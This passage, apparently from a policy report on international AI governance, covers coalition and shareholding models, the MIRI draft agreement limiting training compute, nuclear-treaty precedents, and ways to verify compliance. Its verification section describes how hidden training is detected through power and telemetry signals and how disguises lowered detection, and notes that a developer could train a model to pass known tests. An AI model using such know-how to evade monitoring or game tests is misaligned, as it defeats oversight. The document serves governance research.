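Abecassis and colleagues reply that better methods can make up for some missing compute, and that a project can be useful without leading the field. Even a model slightly behind the frontier would give members more weight in negotiations and a system that no foreign government could switch off. They acknowledge that the model would still run on chips from American companies. The US government could block further sales, although the chips already installed would keep working.

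### Ownership through shares

Nick Bostrom would rather build on existing companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under their host government's rules, while people, funds and governments worldwide buy shares in them. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. A rival whose leaders owned part of the leading company would have somewhat less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 was a step in this direction.

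Bostrom argues that this would also be fairer than an American government project. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If they shared the project equally among themselves and nobody else had any part in it, the coefficient would be

1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

For share ownership today, he estimates 0.90 to 0.92. That is less unequal, but only slightly.

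Owning shares also need not bring much influence. Bostrom suggests classes of share with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, perhaps with the stronger ones reserved for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. His numbers are only illustrative, but they would allow the owners of 1 per cent of the company to outvote the other 99 per cent by about ten to one.

He trusts property law more than international agreements. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that Britain and the United States would continue full atomic cooperation after the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from technology it had helped to develop. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law. The Constitution, by contrast, requires the government to compensate owners, including foreigners, when it takes their private property. But compensation would not restore access. A foreign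 shareholder in Anthropic would still have lost the use of Fable in June 2026, like everyone else.

For stronger protection, Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad and giving each of several countries a cryptographic key. The data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending messages signed with their keys, so stopping them would take a large group of countries rather than just one.

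### Domination by the strongest member

The United States holds the most power in any arrangement that includes it. The order that shut down Fable treated British users like Chinese ones, and a non-binding declaration would not have prevented it. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the order branded allies as adversaries and encouraged them to seek independence from American technology. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, who expects much of the world to turn increasingly to Chinese open-weight models. If the United States leads a coalition to contain China but treats its partners this way, it may push them towards China.

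MacAskill replies that allies should compare his project with the likely alternative, in which the United States builds AGI without them and they have no votes. He wants the other democracies to form a bloc first and bargain together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. His argument gives allies a good reason to join, but it gives everyone else a weaker reason to feel safe. The allies' veto covers only major decisions, and it works only if Washington respects it or the physical safeguards hold.

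The bridge-power project avoids American domination by excluding the United States, but its largest members could dominate the smaller ones. Bostrom's model distributes profits more widely than power, because the host government still makes the rules.

### A rival left outside

A coalition that openly seeks superiority may convince its rivals that they must race. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente strategy harms American interests, even judged by national security alone, chiefly because nobody yet knows how to control the systems that the winner would build. China objects to the exclusion itself. After the San Francisco Declaration, its foreign ministry criticized closed groups and divisions along ideological lines, VOA reports.

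Amodei would answer that China is competing anyway, and that a shortage of chips slows it down whatever its intentions. MacAskill relies more on rewarding countries that stay out of the race. The worked example of a race gives some idea of how large the rewards would have to be. In its lower-risk version, a state that races against an equal rival can expect −60, and losing is worth −100. Suppose the coalition races and a country that holds back receives benefits and guarantees that change the value of losing to *L*. Holding back is then the better choice when

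0.9L + 0.1 × (−200) > −60,

so *L* must be above about −44. The offer would have to remove more than half of the harm of losing. A country with only a one in four chance of winning expects −95 from racing, and would hold back if *L* were above −83.

Rewards should therefore work best on countries that are far behind and worst on China, which is only months behind. They could still keep other countries from starting frontier programmes. For rewards to work, each country would have to believe that the coalition would keep providing them once it had AGI and no longer needed that country's restraint. Nine governments with separate off-switches could not break that promise as easily as a single government could, but they could still agree to break it.

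The bridge-power project would add a competitor, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams can make a race more dangerous. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a project known for responsible development would instead draw researchers away from careless developers. Bostrom's model is the most open to rivals, but he expects China to continue its own programme even if it owns shares in American companies.

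### Whether allies can act fast enough

Intelsat took two years to negotiate, even though the United States wanted an agreement quickly and dealt with few countries. If AI research becomes automated, the period in which an agreement would matter could be shorter than that. Joint decisions could also slow the project after it began, and a rival might overtake it.

MacAskill designed his plan for speed. A small group would sign an interim agreement, the United States would handle daily business, and permanent terms could wait until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. The allies would have less influence as a result. Abecassis and colleagues want managers who can act without waiting for governments to reach consensus, but their plan cannot rely on one dominant member to settle disputes. Bostrom's approach would be quickest because the companies and their shareholders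 already exist.

Pax Silica more than tripled its membership within seven months, largely because members had to commit to very little. Export controls depend less on a large membership than on agreement among the few governments that control essential machines, chips and memory. A coalition could start with those governments and add others later, although smugglers and middlemen would move to countries that had not yet joined.

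### If a member stops being a democracy

MacAskill argues that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of its members. Each country fears being overpowered by the others and will insist on checks, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 5 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian over some period, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

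1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37 per cent,

but the chance that six do, enough to unlock the weights, is about one in a million. The real chance would be higher, because democracies often decline at the same time and for similar reasons.

The founders also have very unequal power. An authoritarian government in New Zealand could do little harm to the project, but one in Washington would have 52 per cent of the votes, half the data centres and the world's strongest armed forces. It could attempt the kind of AI-enabled coup that Forethought fears, although it would already be in office. The allies might stop it with the off-switches if they noticed in time and were willing to use them.

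Amodei would make safeguards against repression a condition of membership, but he wants every country to keep full authority over its own affairs and does not explain who would judge a member that broke the rules. CoCom did not expel Greece when the Greek army seized power. A coalition could cut off a small member's access to chips and models, but it could hardly do the same to the United States. Of these proposals, only the bridge-power project would leave a frontier developer outside the control of an authoritarian American government, and that developer would still need to buy chips from American companies.

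## Agreements that include authoritarian rivals

A coalition of democracies could slow China's AI developers down or reward China for holding back, but it could not make them stop. A limit that covers every frontier system needs the consent of the Chinese Communist Party, and might later need that of other authoritarian governments. Democracies could strike three kinds of bargain with them:

- **Limits on development:** both sides agree not to build certain systems.
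- **Shared benefits:** states that hold back get some of what AI produces elsewhere.
- **Rules on use:** states build what they like but promise not to use it in certain ways.

Rules on use are the easiest to agree on because nobody has to give up a system. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentions this.

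Promises to keep nuclear launch under human control give a dictatorship no technology, and everyone gains if they prevent an accidental war. But a government could hand a launch decision to software without outsiders noticing, and even a promise that was kept would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published the fullest draft of a limit on development in November 2025. Its staff think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that states stop short of it until they can build it safely, which might take decades. The draft limits the number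 of arithmetic operations that a developer may use in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

Under the training limit of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose, people could keep using existing models that exceed it, but developers could not train new ones that large. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the limit, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. MacAskill's joint project would require approval only above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody can predict how much training would make a model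 dangerous.

To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take

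10²⁴ / (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years, to reach the prohibited level. The 760 or so H100s that a data centre can offer Chinese companies under the American export rule of November 2026 would get there in 15 days.

Better methods would gradually defeat a limit on compute. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. At the slowest of these rates, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations today would need only 10²⁴ after

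ln(1,000) / ln(3) ≈ 6.3 years,

and at the fastest rate after 20 months. The draft therefore also restricts research. It covers work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it feasible here because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

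### Who would run it, and what would happen to states that refuse

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, though it could admit more. Its decisions would need the consent of both, and either could veto changes proposed by the technical staff. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other states could suggest amendments, but the two Council members could amend the agreement on their own.

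A state that stayed outside would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. It could still rent monitored chips in member states, unless the members decided to stop that too. If there was credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, then sabotage its project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten such sabotage anyway, and the draft would give members a legal right to carry it out. Any member could attack without asking the Council first. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

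The draft also depends on timing, because it controls how developers train models much more tightly than how people run them. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that existing models could do much to advance AI research. By October 2026 METR estimated that AI accounted for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. Barnett, a co-author of the draft, says that a few chips are enough to run a finished model and that no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Once models can do AI research on their own, an agreement would also have to monitor how people use them, on far smaller clusters.

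### How the agreement would end

The MIRI draft has no end date. It suggests lifting the limits when researchers have a many-year record of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks for precedents in arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of these treaties specifies what would end it entirely, and most of their exit rules concern a single state that wants to leave.

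Every condition Finke considers for relaxing the limits has a weakness. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies could prepare to race as soon as it arrived. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being overruled.

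Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit. During that time, a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing it, which would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The members would have to accept these conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. This postpones the hardest question until people know more, but a government that wanted to race could refuse both the conditions and the extension.

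A member could also leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips for a training run at the limit and starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Members that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time it finished. With 12 months' notice, they would remain bound for another eight months while the outsider trained its model. The concern is realistic, because President George W. Bush justified America's 2002 withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty partly by the threat of missiles from "rogue" states outside the treaty.

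A drawback of short notice is that the other members get only four months' warning if one of them wants to race. The MIRI draft treats departure itself as the danger and requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. The remaining members could still attack it later if it worked towards superintelligence. Small countries might accept these terms, but forcing China or the United States to give up this hardware would risk a war. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI.

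### The Baruch Plan

Some proposals for AI go further and put development under international ownership. The United States proposed this for atomic energy in June 1946, when it alone had the bomb. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, wanted an international authority to own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mines. Under his plan, no state could have used its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working.

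Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss controls. It also refused to give up its veto, and expected America's friends to outvote it in the new authority. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission supported Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, so he might have rejected any terms.

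An AI leader that kept its best models until inspections were working would face the same suspicion. The MIRI draft avoids this by requiring both powers to stop at the same time and giving each a veto. But a violator can use its veto to block the Council's response, which Baruch wanted to prevent. The draft's fallback is each member's right to act alone, which is dangerous to use against a nuclear power.

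*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Boudreaux's argument that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. On this view, a deal on AI is unlikely until the United States and China both see restraint as in their own interest.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty traded

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required less of the great powers. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. Other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

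In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because American protection also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany a reason not to build them. But nearly every state has joined the treaty, including South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs before joining.

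The bargain also failed in several ways. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it disarm. The nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads, which is why many other members feel that they alone kept their promise.

Civilian nuclear technology was sometimes used for weapons or passed to a hostile government. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. In the 1960s the United States supplied a research reactor to Iran, then an ally under the Shah, and the Islamic Republic inherited it in 1979. A supplier of AI chips or model weights would run the same risks.

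### Sharing the benefits of AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies the nuclear model to hardware by proposing a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced AI chips. Countries that cannot make these chips would have a strong reason to join.

AI lacks the rough technical boundary that helps nuclear inspectors. Most power stations use uranium enriched to no more than about 5 per cent, while bombs typically need about 90 per cent. By contrast, the same AI model can teach chemistry, write software and search intercepted messages to identify dissidents. A supplier therefore has to decide what kind of benefit to share as well as how much.

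*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of benefit: resources for building AI, use of finished systems, and money. Chips and technical knowledge are most useful to a country that wants its own AI industry, but they also narrow the gap between leader and follower. Dennis and colleagues cite work suggesting that this could tempt the follower into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Letting a country use a model on the supplier's servers reveals less about the technology but leaves the country dependent on the supplier. Money does not spread dangerous capabilities directly, but a dictator can spend it on the police.

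A payment from one side to the other would not be enough to keep both the United States and China from racing. In the lower-risk version of the race example, each state gets 40 if both hold back and 70 if it races alone. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if it brings a further benefit of more than 30 that a state would lose by racing. If the United States paid China 31, China would get 71 from mutual restraint, but the United States would be left with 9 and would be even more tempted to race. Both states need gains that neither could have without the agreement.

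Trade could provide incentives to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme in which states must restrict trade in AI products with countries that lack a safety certificate. Under the MIRI draft, chip sales between members would normally be approved, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused.

### The moral cost

For China, that clause would undo most American controls on chip sales, so the pact could make ordinary repression easier even if it stopped superintelligence. Inspectors would check that Chinese data centres were not training prohibited models, but the draft does not require them to check whether the police were using the chips to read people's messages. Some of the hardware would not be on the register, because a server with eight H200s can run a model with a trillion weights yet falls below the draft's limits on both computing power and memory.

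A pact might also protect a dictator politically, because governments that rely on his cooperation have a reason to overlook what he does at home. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within months, British intelligence had helped the CIA deliver one of his exiled opponents, Abdel Hakim Belhaj, to a Libyan prison. Britain apologised in 2018. But NATO helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi in 2011, and North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons. Other dictators may therefore demand firmer guarantees of their own survival before they accept limits on AI.

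Agreements with dictatorships do not always strengthen them. The Soviet Union signed major arms-control treaties with the United States in 1972, 1987 and 1991, and collapsed at the end of 1991. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Western governments accepted Europe's post-war borders and Moscow accepted commitments on human rights. Soviet and Czechoslovak dissidents then demanded that their governments honour those commitments.

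Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers their agreement requires, such as tracking researchers and putting AI chips in central facilities. They argue that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, with few ways to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. This is a good answer to the fear of such permanent rule, provided people can control superintelligence at all. It does not help people who already live under a dictatorship, where the police can do a great deal with existing models.

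Those people also have something to lose if their country is left out. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, wherever they were born. They also want to restrict uses that threaten human rights, including surveillance by authoritarian states. Their view gives a Chinese patient a claim to a medicine discovered by AI without giving the Chinese police a claim to a better system for finding dissidents.

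### Control by two capitals

The proposed Executive Council would give the United States and China power over everyone else's AI. It would start with two members, while the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has 35. India or France could be bound by an amendment it had opposed. A small authoritarian state would have no more say than a democracy, but China would have a veto.

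In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing of frontier models and suggested a United Nations body that could set standards and verify compliance. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026).

Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can act quickly and that its membership reflects who leads in AI. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The benchmark estimates from 2026, which put China three to eight months behind, support the six-month figure. A lasting limit on frontier AI therefore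 requires China's participation.

An agreement to limit AI needs some dictatorships more than others. Authoritarian states without frontier developers or chip factories matter mainly because someone could hide chips there, and the members could deal with that by controlling sales. The limit does need China's consent, and whether it is worth having on those terms depends on how large a government thinks the risk of human extinction is. A government that puts the risk at 10 per cent should prefer almost any tolerable bargain with Beijing to a race, while one that considers the risk remote would be giving a dictatorship chips and influence for very little in return.

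### Terms that would reduce the cost

An agreement could state that it leaves members free to criticise one another, impose sanctions over human rights and shelter refugees. This is realistic, because the United States negotiated with Moscow over missiles in the 1980s while pressing it to release dissidents. China would probably ask for a promise of non-interference in return, and democracies could refuse to promise more than they already have in the United Nations Charter.

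Members could also choose benefits that are hard to turn against citizens, such as medicines, weather forecasts and teaching software. More capable models could stay on servers outside the recipient's control, where its police and security services could not use them. Small countries might accept such conditions if the service was good enough. China is unlikely to accept them, because it has capable models of its own and would not want ministries or hospitals to depend on servers that Washington could switch off.

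Chips are harder to agree on. The draft allows the Council to cap the world's annual production, and a separate cap for each country could stop China from stockpiling chips to use if it left the agreement. But China would be unlikely to accept a permanent disadvantage, and the United States would be reluctant to agree to equal caps when it has about seven times as much compute as China. A five-year limit, as Finke suggests, would at least let both sides revise the caps later.

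Governments could share power more widely by adding elected members to the Council. The Security Council has ten elected members alongside its five permanent ones, and they have votes but no individual veto. Under an AI agreement, any amendment that binds other states could require the elected members' approval, while the United States and China kept their vetoes. Decisions would be somewhat slower, but the two powers would gain partners with more reason to enforce the rules.

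Protecting individuals would be much harder. The draft forbids retaliation against people who report violations and requires members to offer them asylum, but a Chinese engineer who revealed a secret data centre might still go to prison before reaching a border. The other members would then have to decide whether to risk the agreement over one person.

Even good terms are unlikely to be adopted soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations now allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist, and suggest that governments start with declarations and confidential exchanges about data centres. These steps would give a dictatorship little technology or protection, but they would not stop either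 side from building superintelligence.

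## Checking and enforcing an agreement

A state that stops building frontier systems takes a large risk if its rival can secretly continue, so an agreement needs verification. To check a limit on AI training, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are, what they compute and who uses the resulting models.

The checks don't have to be perfect. In the lower-risk version of the race example, each state gets 40 from mutual restraint, 70 from racing alone and −60 from a mutual race. Suppose that inspectors catch a violation with probability *q*, early enough for the other state to resume racing and draw level. Cheating then pays only when

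70(1 − q) − 60q > 40,

so it stops paying once *q* exceeds 23 per cent, even without sanctions. A cautious government would want better odds, because a violation that inspectors missed would leave it with −110.

### Why large training runs are the natural target

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Reaching 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, therefore takes

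10²⁴ / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds,

which is 29 days for 1,000 chips and about five years for 16. (Sixteen chips could finish in two years with 8-bit numbers and less waiting.) Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare four proposed limits, two of which are set at 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would occupy 1,000 chips for 79 years, so a developer would need 100,000 or more. That many chips cost billions of dollars and need as much electricity as a city.

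Producing one answer with a model takes far less computing than training it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a fragment of text), so training a model with 100 billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations. Running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token it writes. One chip can do the arithmetic for a 1,000-token answer in half a second, and no inspector could check every answer.

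But a government gains power from a model by running it. If the 1,000 chips worked as efficiently as they did in training, which is a generous assumption, they could run 40,000 copies of the finished model, each writing 50 word fragments a second. A secret police force could use those copies to read intercepted messages, and an army could use them to look for flaws in an enemy's software. A limit on training affects how capable the copies are, but not how many a government can run or what it uses them for.

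### How a fixed threshold loses its force

Scher and colleagues assume that training methods improve threefold each year. At that rate, about 10²³ operations would achieve in two years what 10²⁴ do now, and 16 chips could finish the training run in 200 days instead of five years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

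Newer chips make the problem worse by fitting the same compute into a smaller building. Members could keep lowering the threshold, but inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller sites. If a dangerous training run needed 10,000 H100s today, it would need 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors would lose the ability to find unknown sites long before the ability to monitor known ones.

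### Counting and finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to count because few companies make them. Inspectors could register each chip at TSMC's packaging plants, follow it to a data centre, and compare the totals with sales by the three firms that make high-bandwidth memory. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 methods by readiness and thinks such a registry needs engineering work but no new research.

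Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Chinese owners hold another 1.1 million, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch AI could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in a month, though nothing suggests that one owner has all the unaccounted-for chips.

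Even a known owner may not disclose where the chips are. Epoch AI has matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular data centres, using public sources and looking only for large sites. Such sites can be identified in satellite images by their cooling equipment. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records help less, because smelters and paper mills also draw steady power day and night, but inspectors can use them to decide where to look.

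A chip can also help to prove its own location. A server in a known place sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2.

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away from it. This test cannot distinguish Malaysia from Singapore, but it can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

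The US Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require checks on the location of chips, through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found signals the cheapest of these. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

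Nvidia has since announced that some overseas cloud companies must use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the world's total. China would be very unlikely to accept a tool run by an American company as proof, so a treaty would need a version that both sides could examine.

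### Checking what the chips compute

A chip's electricity use varies with its work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They could distinguish training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, partly because training regularly updates the model's weights. They then disguised the training in four ways. One disguise cut detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, but an additional test raised it to at least 98.

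In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used readings from chips' own monitoring software to identify hidden training with 98 per cent accuracy on nine types of chip. This method requires no new equipment, but inspectors would have to trust software on the operator's machines.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a detector built only from recordings of the work an operator has declared. The detector flags anything that looks different, so it does not need to be taught what training looks like. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted between five seconds and four minutes, with a typical delay of three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to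 look for patterns across many chips. The test used one chip and a very small model, and the method works only if inspectors supervise a complete recording of the permitted work.

A power meter for a whole data centre would be simpler to install. Modelling in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) suggests that it could detect large training runs in which all the chips work in step, but that other jobs with a similar rhythm would cause false alarms.

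These sensors can establish that training is happening, but not what the model is learning. For that, inspectors need records of the work itself. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device that computes a hash of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short string that would change if anyone altered the data, but does not reveal the data. Inspectors would keep the hashes and later ask the operator for the original data behind a random sample. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* checks find at least one false record is

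1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but nobody has built one yet. Inspectors would also have to rerun the declared work and get the same results, which is difficult because AI computations do not always repeat exactly.

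### Users and insiders

AI companies and cloud providers already keep some customer records, and an agreement could require them to verify customers' identities. Ansari considers such checks feasible soon, though a provider cannot see what its customers do elsewhere. Nobody has comparable records for an open-weight model run on a private server.

Military use is even harder to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rate the ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how their November understanding on military AI would work.

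People can report violations that sensors miss. Inspectors could interview engineers, staff could report violations through protected channels, and intelligence agencies would keep spying. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests giving employees who object a representative to speak for them, so that they can stay anonymous. If each person who knew about a secret project had a one in a thousand chance of reporting it, a project known to 1,000 people would have a 63 per cent chance of exposure, and one known to 100 people would have about a 10 per cent chance. As AI agents take over research and engineering, fewer people will need to know about such a project, which would make exposure less likely.

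### How ready the methods are

Ansari's ratings, published in April 2026, put the methods that would establish the most at the bottom:

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Trade records | Roughly where chips have gone | Usable now |
| Inspections | What is at a known site | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | That a site uses a lot of electricity | Usable now |
| Timed signals | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
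| Chip registry | How many new chips exist and who has them | Near-term |
| Operation counters in chips | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research |
| Cryptographic proof of training | How a developer trained a particular model | Needs research |

Building counters into chips would take 18 months to four years, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install separate devices in as little as several months of focused work, because making them does not require the most advanced factories. But they concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, though they probably could after five years of serious effort.

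In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are similarly hopeful about the long run. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Each could eventually be enough to verify compliance by itself, and using them together would cover the gaps in any one. For now, only the last three, which rely on people, are close to ready, and their effectiveness is unclear. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also find that the methods vary in maturity and need further testing.

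Five years from 2025 is 2030, well after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. An agreement made sooner would have to rely on inspectors in the data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that access to sites can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors with permanent access to a site could count its chips, examine its cables and confirm that machines are switched off. This is probably the only adequate option for the next few years, but it also exposes the most secrets.

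### Inspecting without exposing secrets

A Chinese inspector in an American data centre might learn how a company trains its models, what the armed forces use them for, or how to steal the weights. China would face the same risks from American inspectors. Inspectors also need to keep the details of their tests secret, since a developer who knew exactly which dangerous abilities they were testing for could train a model to pass.

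Computers can do some of the checking without showing either side the other's data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Each party could inspect the code before it ran on private data from more than one organisation, and the code revealed only the result. The parties can check beforehand exactly what a program will store or send, whereas a human inspector remembers whatever they see.

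The demonstration used confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. Harack thinks it is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against the intelligence services of a great power. He suggests that rival states build a neutral data centre and guard it together. A developer would register hashes of its work during development, then bring the original data to the neutral site, where agreed programs would test it. No such site exists, and each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the site's chips. Cankaya and colleagues reduce that problem by letting the operator watch the line that carries the hashes to the inspectors and confirm that it carries nothing else.

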